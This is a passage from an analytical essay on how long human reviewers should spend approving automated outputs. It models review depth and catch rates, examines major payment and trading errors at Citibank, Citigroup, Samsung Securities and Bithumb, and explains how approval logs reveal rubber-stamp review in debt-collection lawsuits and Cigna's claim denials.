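Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The worker stops when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save. If three minutes catch 60% of wrong payments, *k* is about 3.3 minutes. With staff time at $1 a minute, an error rate of 2% and no repair costs, the formula gives these results:

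| Loss per wrong payment | Best length of review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | No review | 0% |
| $250 | 1.4 minutes | 35% |
| $500 | 3.7 minutes | 67% |
| $5,000 | 11.2 minutes | 97% |

At a loss of $250, a three-minute review only breaks even, but a shorter one makes a small profit. A loss ten times as large justifies a review about three times as long, so even very costly errors do not justify hours reviewing the same screen. The 97% is too high, though, because the model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, even one that isn't visible on the screen.

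In the model, if each missed error costs $500, about 6.5 of every 1,000 payments go out wrong whether the software gets 2% or 10% of them wrong, because a sensible clerk checks for longer when errors are more common. Better software therefore saves checking time but leaves the number of missed errors unchanged, until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

This holds only if the worker knows the true error rate. In Lijo's main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and dealing with a missed one takes ten hours. A worker who thinks the software is ten times as accurate as it is can save about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who thinks it is ten times less accurate than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. An organisation that is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards assuming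 a high one.

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. The reviewer, a Claude model, received a brief that another AI system had drafted, containing nine financial figures. It could look up each figure in the company filings, one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check would save time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error.

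When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewers caught these shares of the planted errors:

| Lookups | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup was by far the most productive. At an error rate of 2%, a full check takes more time than it saves, but a single lookup takes three minutes and saves an expected 3.8. But when the AI reviewers could choose how many lookups to make, they made either none or all nine in 96% of reviews, and they switched from one to the other near the 4.5% threshold.

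Lijo then told some reviewers that 3% of drafts contained errors when the true figure was 30%. Most of them checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. Advising them to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing an error corrected it, whereas radiologists and physicians often miss errors that are in front of them. The experiment was small and used one model with its costs written into its instructions. It supports the point that a vendor's accuracy figure can lead reviewers to check less, but its 100% correction rate doesn't indicate how many errors a clerk would catch.

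### When the working day sets the depth

Reviewing a thousand payments for three minutes each takes 50 hours, so it needs nearly seven people working a 7.5-hour day. A single clerk who must clear the queue in one day can spend an average of only 27 seconds on each payment, even if the written policy requires three minutes. The target and the headcount determine how long a review takes, so reviews can become weaker without anyone deciding that they should.

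On the same search curve, a 27-second review catches about 13% of errors, so the clerk would stop 2 or 3 of the 20 wrong payments instead of 12. Using those 7.5 hours for 150 proper reviews is better only if someone chooses the 150 well. Picked at random, they would contain 3 wrong payments, and the clerk would catch about 2. They would need to contain at least 5 for the clerk to catch more than by glancing at every payment. This comparison probably overstates what a quick glance catches, because a clerk may need most of the 27 seconds just to open the invoice.

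According to research that Naito cites, when patent examiners receive a promotion that cuts their hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Reviewers with less time apparently become more lenient, and a manager who counts completed reviews would see this as higher output.

Naito calculates that if the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before the work exceeds their available time. Naito therefore favours capping the work that enters the queue, as a large preprint server did in 2026 when it limited each author to two submissions a month. A company can set such a cap more easily than a patent office, because it controls how many payments its own agent may prepare in a day.

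Reviewing one output can also delay other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts that delay as part of the cost of a review, so an output must be riskier to justify a review on a busy day than on a quiet one. In the payment example, if the delay added $3 to the cost of each review, the break-even loss would double to $500.

These costs explain much of the pressure to require approval for fewer outputs. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a consultancy's guide for executives, estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service for a bank. The estimate comes from the firm's own analysis and leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. For signing up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. At three minutes per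 review, that would take 5 to 10 hours for every 1,000 runs, compared with 50 hours if they reviewed every run.

### Catastrophic losses and legal duties

Break-even reasoning can undervalue reviews that prevent rare but ruinous errors. Suppose that one payment in ten million contains an error that costs the company $20 million. The expected loss is $2 per payment, so a review that catches 60% of such errors saves $1.20 per payment. If the review costs $3, the company should skip it under the break-even rule. But at 250,000 payments a year, the company would face such a loss about once in 40 years, and it might not survive it. The expected loss would be the same if the $20 million were spread over 200,000 losses of $100, which a solvent company could absorb. The company is also unlikely to know the true frequency of such errors, since its records probably contain none.

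Much of this problem comes from averaging over payments that have little in common. A $20 million error can usually happen only in a very large payment. If the company makes 250 of those a year, the same risk works out at one in 10,000 for each, and a review saves $1,200 on average. The rule therefore strongly favours review when the company applies it to large payments separately. A fixed limit can then keep errors in the remaining payments from becoming catastrophic, for instance by preventing the software from sending more than $50,000 without approval.

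A small payment to someone under sanctions, or one wrong limit in a drug specification, can do great harm. Naito argues that the absolute number of failures is what matters when harm is severe or irreversible. An organisation can work backwards from the number it will accept. If 10 of a million outputs a year would cause such harm and it can tolerate one, it needs to catch 90% of them. If the volume doubles at the same error rate, it needs to catch 95%. The radiologists at work caught 70% of the cancers, so a lone reviewer is unlikely to be enough. The organisation then needs automatic checks as well, or has to keep the software out of that task. Lonkar similarly proposes a separate error limit for each critical field, such as the amount or account identifier, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset errors there.

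Where the law requires a person to review each decision, a company cannot skip the review because it costs $3 and saves only $1.20. The company can still use such calculations to decide where to spend time beyond the legal minimum and whether it has enough staff to meet that minimum. If the law requires meaningful review and that takes three minutes per decision, a company with one clerk can lawfully release about 150 such decisions a day.

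## What approvers see and can stop: payment and trading errors

A three-minute review is worthwhile only if the approver can tell from the screen what will happen and can stop it. In five large errors between 2018 and 2026, money, shares or bitcoin moved because one of these conditions was not met or because nobody was reviewing.

A person made the original mistake in all five cases, and generative AI was not central to any of them. The cases differ in how much the software did with the mistaken entry and in who looked at the result.

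| Case | What a person got wrong | What software did | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank's Revlon payment, 2020 | The settings for an interest payment | Sent about $900 million to lenders | Three people |
| Citigroup's London basket trade, 2022 | Typed a dollar value into the quantity field | Created 349 sell orders | The trader who typed it |
| Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, 2024 | Left zeros in an amount field | Posted the amount to an account | Two people |
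| Samsung Securities' dividend, 2018 | Entered shares instead of won | Credited 2.8 billion shares | No effective check |
| Bithumb's reward payout, 2026 | Entered bitcoin instead of won | Credited 620,000 bitcoin | Nobody, because the approval step was missing |

The Revlon payment and the London trade are the closest examples of people approving an automated output, because software worked out the transfers and orders and people then released them. The $81 trillion credit was a human entry that software posted. At Samsung Securities and Bithumb, software turned one human entry into hundreds or thousands of credits. An approver would have seen much the same screen if an AI agent had filled in the fields, so the design lessons also apply to approving an agent's entries.

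### Three approvals of one misunderstanding

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, according to Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*.

According to the trial court's judgment of February 2021, the easiest way to make this payment in the bank's loan software was to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to divert the principal to an internal account so that only the interest left the bank. Diverting the principal required changing three settings. The employee who entered the payment changed only one. That employee, the colleague who checked the payment and the manager who gave the final approval all believed that one was enough.

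During the last steps, a warning appeared that funds would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount. The same warning would have appeared on a correct payment, because interest was supposed to leave the bank. All three people examined the settings, but nothing on the screen showed the effect of those settings in dollars. A fourth approver with the same belief about the software would have approved the payment too. This is an extreme case of the dependence between checkers that Panko measured with spreadsheets.

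Getting the money back took more than two years. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The trial court let them keep it under New York's "discharge-for-value" doctrine, which can protect a creditor who is mistakenly sent money it is owed and has no notice of the mistake. In September 2022, three Second Circuit judges overturned that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). They did so because Revlon's debt was not yet due and the transfer was unusual enough to have put the lenders on notice of an error, according to an article republished by the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's running record of the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

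So Citigroup's chances of recovering the money depended partly on the loan's repayment date, which was unrelated to how well anyone had checked the payment. Lake also links the episode to a $400 million fine from a US bank regulator, though regulators had wider concerns about the bank's controls.

### 711 warnings, 18 of them visible

The London trade is the best documented of the five, because two British regulators investigated it and published what the trader saw at each stage. The details here come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) unless attributed to the other regulator.

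On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. One of the usual tools for building a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software produced 349 sell orders with a total value of $444 billion.

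The trader checked the total in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. That morning the price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price. The field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

Next came a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which had already stopped individual orders. The rest were *soft warnings*, which the trader could dismiss. One soft warning was meant to catch this kind of mistake by appearing whenever a whole basket exceeded $100 million. But calculating the basket's total value (the "wave notional") required the missing price, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". It was also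 at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

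| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| They were still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| The market bought them before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

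Automatic controls stopped or suspended 94% of the basket by value, while the staff monitoring trading stopped none of it. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not pass them on. As the market fell, its staff called other desks and read newswires to find out why. A second team's monitoring system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email about the other eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

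The trader noticed something was wrong while looking at a separate risk system for another reason. The system should have shown a $1.075 billion position that would gain if shares rose, but it showed an $800 million position that would gain if they fell, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10, 14 minutes after releasing it. One broad European index had dropped just over 4% within five minutes of the start of selling. Citigroup lost $48 million.

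### What the regulators made of it

In May 2024 the FCA fined the brokerage £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling early. Both regulators accepted that the trader's typing was the immediate cause, but they penalised the firm because its systems should have stopped the order.

The regulators' main complaint was that Citigroup's London desk had no hard block. The equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013 that cancelled any basket above a set total, which stood at $4 billion in 2022. With such a limit in London, none of the orders would have reached the market. (American securities rules separately require brokers to set pre-trade limits.) The FCA also took the gap into account when it calculated the fine. It started from 15% of the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York got its limit, and then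 made reductions. A company that installs a control in one office but not another may therefore face a larger fine the longer the gap lasts.

The FCA considers that a well-designed pop-up gives a trader a chance to pause and review an order. But the pop-up in this case mixed hard blocks with soft warnings, listed several kinds of limit together, and let the trader dismiss all the soft warnings without reading them. The PRA observed that traders could click through it "with ease".

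Traders on the desk had probably learned to override warnings. In November 2020 another trader there closed a warning that turned out to matter, and explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The law firm Linklaters suggests that traders may have learned from the interface to override it. Citigroup could have looked into this, since its internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft limits in the European equities business were appropriate.

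Hard blocks can also fail if they are too loose. London had one for individual orders, but its limit of $2 billion per share let through most of the 349 orders. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price had moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. In a different Citigroup system, traders changed a maximum-value limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that company policy required. Only 31 of those changes were increases, but because traders could raise the limit themselves, it was in effect a soft warning.

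Within two weeks of the trade, the firm had given London a $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit for single orders to $250 million. The new basket limit would not block a $58 million trade entered at 60 times its intended size (about $3.5 billion), so the firm still depends on someone reading a warning to catch errors of that size.

### Fifteen zeros on a backup screen

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), which carries the Financial Times' report, traces the error to a workaround. A sanctions filter had held up four small transactions for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. They remained stuck after staff cleared them, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen.

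The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but did not. A second official, who was supposed to check the transaction before it went through the next business day, also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

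No money left the bank. Citigroup told Lake that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts, that a payment that large could never have gone out, and that other controls would have stopped it. This is believable, since the amount was about 540 times the bank's own market value. The case is therefore weak evidence about losses, but it is good evidence about checking because it shows that two people can miss even an amount as absurd as $81 trillion on a screen.

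Lake quotes an accountant who suspected gaps in training, alert thresholds or the bank's culture. Training might have helped somewhat, but an amount field that started empty would have been cheaper and removed this trap for everyone. The third employee may have been no more careful than the other two. Checking balances made the error easier to see, because a total that has changed by $81 trillion stands out more than a row of zeros on an unfamiliar form.

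Three cases don't show that Citigroup's approvers are the worst in banking. The cases became public because Citibank went to court to get its money back, regulators published their findings and someone showed the Financial Times an internal report. That report recorded ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of that size were unusual among US banks, but banks don't have to report them, so there are no public figures to compare.

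### The right number in the wrong unit

Samsung Securities, a South Korean brokerage, owed a dividend of 1,000 won for each share that its employees held under a company plan. On 6 April 2018, an official entered 1,000 shares instead. The system credited about 2,000 employees with 2,812,950,000 new shares, worth some 112 trillion won, or $105 billion.

The intended payment was 2,812,950,000 won, about $2.6 million. The digits were the same in both versions, per share and in total, so a checker who compared the figures with the payment plan would have seen no difference unless they also read the unit.

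According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months*, the number of new shares was dozens of times the maximum allowed by the company's articles of association. This was an obvious reason for the software to reject them. A Korean court later found that the brokerage had no internal monitoring mechanism for the employee dividend system, according to The Korea Times (2021). Within days of the error, the head of South Korea's financial supervisor had called it "a problem in the system" rather than a simple human mistake, Aju Daily reported.

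Employees sold some of the shares within 37 minutes. The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Securities Employees Who Sold 'Ghost Stocks' Receive Increased Fines* puts the sales at 5.34 million shares, worth about 190 billion won. Those shares were 0.2% of what the company had credited, but the share price fell by as much as 11.7%, and the company spent about 9.5 billion won compensating investors.

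Bloomberg's *Samsung Securities CEO Resigns After $105 Billion Stock Blunder* reports that the regulator's penalties included a fine of 144 million won, a six-month ban on new brokerage clients and a three-month suspension for the chief executive, who resigned. The fine was much smaller than the compensation, and claims continued for years. The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses* reports that South Korea's Supreme Court has since upheld an award of 1.86 billion won to the National Pension Service, making the brokerage liable for half of the assessed damage.

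Nearly eight years later, the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb made almost the same mistake. On the evening of 6 February 2026, it meant to pay small rewards, most of them around 2,000 won, to customers who had taken part in a promotion. Staff entered the rewards in bitcoin instead of won. *Bithumb's Payout Error* (Miller, 2026) gives the intended total as 620,000 won, roughly $400. The exchange credited 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 60 trillion won.

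Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoin. It could hand out 15 times as many because an exchange of this kind first records a trade or payout in its own ledger, and nothing checked that entry against the coins it held. Some recipients sold, and the price on the exchange dropped sharply. Bithumb offered customers who had sold at the low prices 110% of the difference, and Lee (2026) reports in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* that it paid users about 2.5 billion won. In April, Bithumb was taking legal steps to recover seven of the bitcoin, according to Miller.

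According to Financial News (2026), Bithumb's chief executive told parliament that an upgrade of the operating system had left out the multi-person approval step for such payouts, and that the company had failed to set up a separate account to limit what a promotion could pay out. The PRA describes a similar accident at Citigroup. In January 2021, engineers switched off a duplicate control, and a software bug switched off several others with it. Nobody noticed until May, when the system sent an exchange more than a million orders for one share in about half an hour. A company can therefore lose an approval step or a hard block without anyone deciding to remove it, so it should test both after every software change.

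Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that Bithumb had made two earlier mistaken payouts, which its chief executive described as very small. It also reports that regulators had inspected the exchange several times since 2021 without detecting the weak controls.

### What the Korean regulator required

South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) inspected the country's five main exchanges after the Bithumb payout. *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), which the FSC published in April, reports that most of the exchanges had inadequate controls over risky transactions that staff enter by hand, such as reward payouts. Three of the five compared their ledgers with their actual coins only once a day.

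The FSC required other safeguards besides a second approval. Exchanges must keep separate accounts for high-risk transactions, which limits the loss from a mistake to the account's balance. Software must block any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. When staff enter a payout, a third party must cross-check the entry, and larger payouts need more senior approval or several approvals. Exchanges must also compare their ledgers with the coins they hold every five minutes and halt trading automatically if the gap is large.

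The rule about units addresses this error most directly, but it works only if somebody has recorded the plan separately. If the software takes the plan from the same form as the payout, both will be in bitcoin, so their units will match. The level of approval should depend on the payout's value in won, because a payout of "2,000" looks minor before it is converted.

### Designing the approver's screen

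A limit on implausible amounts is probably the cheapest of these design choices. In each of the five cases, the company already had a figure that would have exposed the error.

| Case | Figure the company already had | What it processed | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon | $7.8 million in interest | About $900 million | 115 |
| London trade | $4 billion limit in New York | $444 billion | 111 |
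| $81 trillion credit | $280 in the original transactions | $81 trillion | 290 billion |
| Samsung Securities | 2.8 billion won in dividends | 112 trillion won | 40,000 |
| Bithumb | 42,000 bitcoin in its possession | 620,000 bitcoin | 15 |

These gaps are so wide that even a generous limit would have worked, but their width is also why the cases are famous. A fixed limit would not have been enough in the Revlon case, because a bank that administers large loans does sometimes pay out $900 million. A more useful rule there would have been to hold any payment that differed from the interest due.

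The approver has to catch errors within the limits, so they need to see the consequence of approving as well as the input. For the clerk in the payment example, the screen might state that £42,000 will go to an account that the supplier added yesterday, and that the last six payments to this supplier were between £3,900 and £4,400. The comparison with past payments matters as much as the total. Even a correct figure does little good if it appears in a box that people habitually close. The London trader saw a total of $196 billion on the last screen and still clicked "OK", just after dismissing 711 warnings.

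Software should block a transaction when it cannot calculate the consequence. In the London trade, one missing price disabled two safeguards. The first displayed a plausible but wrong number, and the second showed that no number was available but let the trader proceed. Blocking the order would have been inconvenient on a bank holiday morning, but much less harmful than the $48 million loss.

Approvers also need fewer warnings. Nearly all of the 711 came from a single mistake, so one warning that the basket was worth $444 billion, against a usual limit of $100 million, could have replaced most of them. Where several warnings are unavoidable, those for the largest amounts should come first. The PRA describes an incident in May 2018 in which a Citigroup monitoring system did not rank its alerts by size or urgency. Staff dealt with the buying half of a matched pair of orders but did not see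 the alert for the selling half until the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Software could also require a separate response to each serious warning, such as typing the amount, though people will soon do that automatically too if most of the warnings are false.

The two Citigroup errors of 2022 and 2024 suggest that a second checker should see different evidence. The people who caught the errors were looking at a risk position and an account balance, while the approvers who missed them were looking at entry screens. For an ordinary payment, the checker could enter the expected amount, currency and account from the original contract before seeing what the first person or the software had prepared. Software can then compare the two entries and flag any mismatch, such as won in one and bitcoin in the other.

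Finally, a company can delay transactions it cannot reverse. The London algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled. By contrast, Samsung's employees and Bithumb's customers could almost immediately sell what they had received. In 2013, an input error in an automated options program cost the brokerage Hanmaek about 46.2 billion won and bankrupted it, according to The Investor.

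A delay helps only if a person or program learns something new before it ends. Citigroup's $81 trillion entry went through on the business day after the second official checked it, but the extra time didn't help because nobody compared the balances until after the bank had posted it. A company with a supplier's invoice due in 30 days could hold every unusually large payment overnight, telephone the supplier in the morning and lose almost nothing. A trader hedging a client's order cannot wait that long, so a trading firm has to rely more on hard blocks and on releasing large orders in small pieces.

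## How to recognise approval without review

The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment examined it but misunderstood what they saw, whereas other approvers barely look at what they approve. Managers can often detect approval without review from the approval log, which records who approved each output, when, and sometimes how long the file was open. But most log entries have more than one explanation, so a manager who relies on a single sign will accuse some careful reviewers and miss some careless ones.

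### Six signs in an approval log

| Sign | What it establishes | What may explain it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds per item | The reviewer read very little on that screen | They checked the item earlier or somewhere else |
| Hundreds of items per person per day | The average review was short | The check is simple |
| Nearly everything approved | Very little by itself | Nearly everything was correct |
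| Approvals in batches | The reviewer released many items with one action | They had already examined each one |
| Identical comments | The comments are no evidence of review | The same check gave the same result each time |
| Rejections that a manager always overrules | The reviewer does not control what goes out | The rejections were false alarms |

The most useful sign is the time between opening a payment and approving it. A short time can rule out a review, but a clerk may open a payment and go to lunch, so a long time does not confirm one. To know what counts as short, someone has to time a careful colleague doing the required steps. If comparing an account number with the supplier's record takes 40 seconds, a clerk who approves in five seconds did not make the comparison in that time, though they may have made it earlier.

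An average review time of 30 seconds could mean 30 seconds on every payment, or two seconds on nine payments in ten and nearly five minutes on the tenth. The second pattern may be better if the long reviews fall on large payments and newly changed accounts. If they fall at random, the clerk was probably just interrupted.

Daily volume is a cruder measure because it gives only the longest average review time that would fit into the working day. The actual average may be far shorter, since a clerk may have approved everything in the last half-hour.

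The share approved is the figure that managers quote most readily and the hardest to interpret. If 99% of outputs are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. In the earlier example, with 20 wrong payments among 1,000, four very different clerks would have these records:

| Clerk | Wrong payments stopped | Correct payments stopped | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
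| Catches 60% and raises no false alarms | 12 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Stops every 50th payment without reading any | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The best clerk and the one who stops payments blindly have the same approval rate. The share becomes informative only when somebody has estimated the error rate independently, for example by checking a random sample of payments before the clerk sees them. It then sets a limit on the catch rate:

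highest possible catch rate = share rejected ÷ error rate before review

If 5% of the sampled payments are wrong and the clerk rejects 0.5% of payments, the clerk catches at most 10% of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. An approval rate that stays the same when the error rate rises is also suspicious.

Batch approvals and repeated comments mostly reflect how an organisation designed its approval form. A clerk who checks 50 payments one by one and then releases them together leaves the same timestamp as a clerk who checked none. A comment such as "account matches supplier record" may be true 900 times in a row. A comment that includes a specific detail, such as the date on which the supplier confirmed a new account, is better evidence of review because somebody can check it. Variety alone is weak evidence because an AI system can now write a different comment for every approval.

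When a manager releases every payment that a clerk stops, the only way to find out why is to check those payments. If most were wrong, the clerk has no real authority, like the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged them from overriding the algorithm. If all were fine, the clerk may be guessing. The pattern tends to disappear with time, because a clerk whose rejections are always overturned will probably stop making them, and the log will then show a 100% approval rate and no conflict.

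### Lawsuits approved in four seconds

Several of these signs appear together in the records of Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm that sued people over unpaid debts. In October 2011, it sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Bock settled for $3,000 and sued the firm, arguing that no lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the complaint against him. Federal judge McNulty's opinion, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), describes the firm's approval step in unusual detail.

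Non-lawyer staff and software did nearly all the work. They checked whether the debtor had died or gone bankrupt, whether the address was valid and whether the time limit for suing had passed. Software then filled in a standard one-page complaint and put it in a queue for the one lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey cases. The lawyer saw the complaint on one screen and a summary of the debt, with any warnings from earlier checks, on the other. If everything matched, the lawyer typed "GD", for "good", which added an electronic signature and sent the complaint to be filed with the court.

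Computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. The lawyer reviewed 673 complaints that day, approved 663 and rejected 10.

The four seconds spent on Bock's case are strong evidence of approval without review. No lawyer at the firm had seen the case before, so the usual innocent explanation for such speed does not apply. The daily total is much weaker evidence. An eight-hour day leaves up to 43 seconds for each of the 673 complaints, so anyone who looked only at the total could have overestimated the time spent on Bock's case by a factor of ten.

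The lawyer rejected ten complaints, so he or she seems to have been paying some attention, at least to mismatches and warnings. But nobody at the firm had seen Bock's agreement with the bank or the contract under which the firm's client, Midland Funding, had bought the debt. If those documents failed to support 5% of that day's complaints, or about 34, the ten rejections could have caught at most 30% of them, and probably caught far fewer, since the documents were not on either screen.

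McNulty did not object to the automation, and wrote that the law on debt collection "does not mandate drudgery". The breach was the signature, which implied to Bock that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. Under the ruling, a lawyer who signs a complaint must have drafted or carefully reviewed it, and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. A lawyer who studied the same two screens for ten minutes might meet the first requirement but would still struggle to meet the second. A log should therefore record which documents the reviewer opened as well as the time spent.

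The firm argued that the allegations against Bock were true. McNulty called this a "red herring", because the false statement was the implied one about the lawyer's involvement. An organisation can therefore break a rule on review even when no errors get through, so a good error record is not a complete defence.

How much review the law requires is less settled. McNulty acknowledged that there were few precedents and that reasonable people could disagree about the standard, but he considered four seconds too short by any reasonable standard. An earlier New York ruling was stricter. It required the lawyer to look at the credit card agreement and the client's own file, and did not accept checks by paralegals or another law firm as a substitute. McNulty preferred a more general test.

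When the firm appealed, two federal agencies supported Bock and wrote that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). The appeal judges questioned at the hearing whether the standard was realistic, but they never ruled on it. In 2016 they sent the case back for a decision on whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm that allows a person to sue in federal court, and in May 2017 the lower court again found for Bock, as insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff* reports. The case is a clear warning to firms with similar records, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

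### The consumer bureau's orders

One of those two agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), also acted directly against debt-collection firms, including Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm it sued. The firm allegedly filed more than 350,000 collection suits in one state between 2009 and 2013, according to the law firm Goodwin (2015). American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm $3.1M for Robo-Lawsuits* reports that one of the firm's lawyers signed over 130,000 in two years. Consumerist's *Law Firm Must Pay $3.1M For Operating Automated Debt-Collection Lawsuit “Factory”* (2015) quotes the bureau's complaint, which described lawyers "waiting at the end of an assembly line" and said the firm expected them to spend less than a minute on each suit.

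The bureau announced a settlement of the Hanna case on 28 December 2015, and it became final on 6 January 2016, according to Venable's *Law Firm Settles CFPB Lawsuit on Debt Collection* (2016). The debt collectors' trade association NARCA (2015) pointed out that the firm admitted no liability and that no court decided the facts. The figures for Hanna are therefore allegations, whereas those in the Bock case came from the firm's own records and were practically undisputed.

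The CFPB reached its settlement with Pressler & Pressler in April 2016. According to the CFPB, the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm and two of its partners paid $1 million, and a company that bought debts and passed them to the firm paid $1.5 million. The order requires the firm to obtain and review documents about the individual account before it sues or threatens to sue, and to keep an electronic record showing that it follows the proper procedures. It does not set a minimum time for review. These requirements are better than a minimum time, which a lawyer could meet by leaving a file open.

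In a later case, the CFPB alleged that another firm, Forster & Garbus, had falsely presented its lawyers as meaningfully involved in preparing lawsuits. The firm had about 10 or 11 lawyers at any one time. The proposed order included a $100,000 penalty, and the CFPB also wanted the firm to drop any pending lawsuit that it could not support with documents a lawyer had reviewed. Dropping those lawsuits could cost a firm with a large backlog more than the penalty.

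The people these firms sued bore the risk of error. Pressler & Pressler won most of its cases by default, because the people it sued did not defend themselves. The lack of review did little harm to those who owed exactly what the firm claimed, but someone who owed less, or nothing, could lose in court without any lawyer having looked at the evidence. The bureau did not say how many of the debts were wrong, and the firm could hardly have known either.

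### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

The American health insurer Cigna has software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", that compares the treatment on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If the two do not match, the software flags the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

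With batches of that kind, 1.2 seconds is the total time divided by the number of claims. It does not show that a doctor spent about a second on each claim, and the doctor may have looked at none of them. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records.

The table below compares one Cigna doctor, who denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, with the two debt-collection lawyers. The third column assumes a 40-hour week spent only on approvals.

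| Reviewer | Volume | Longest possible average | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer at Hanna | About 1,300 lawsuits a week | 1 minute 51 seconds | Less than a minute expected |
| Lawyer at Pressler & Pressler | 673 complaints in a day | 43 seconds | 4 seconds for Bock's |
| Medical director at Cigna | 121,000 denials in two months | 9.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds on average for all doctors |

The Cigna doctor handled too many cases to have read the medical records. The lawyers could have checked names and amounts at the volume they handled, but hardly the contracts behind them.

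Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. In a longer reply, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 tests and treatments, applies only after the patient has received care, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also says that PxDx uses simple sorting technology and no algorithms or AI. That distinction matters little here, because software that matches codes and proposes a denial still produces an automated output.

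The 94% is a good example of an approval rate that doesn't measure human review, because software paid those claims without a doctor. The share of proposed denials that the doctors reversed would be more useful, but neither Cigna nor ProPublica gives it. The former doctors said that the totals in Cigna's records were all denials.

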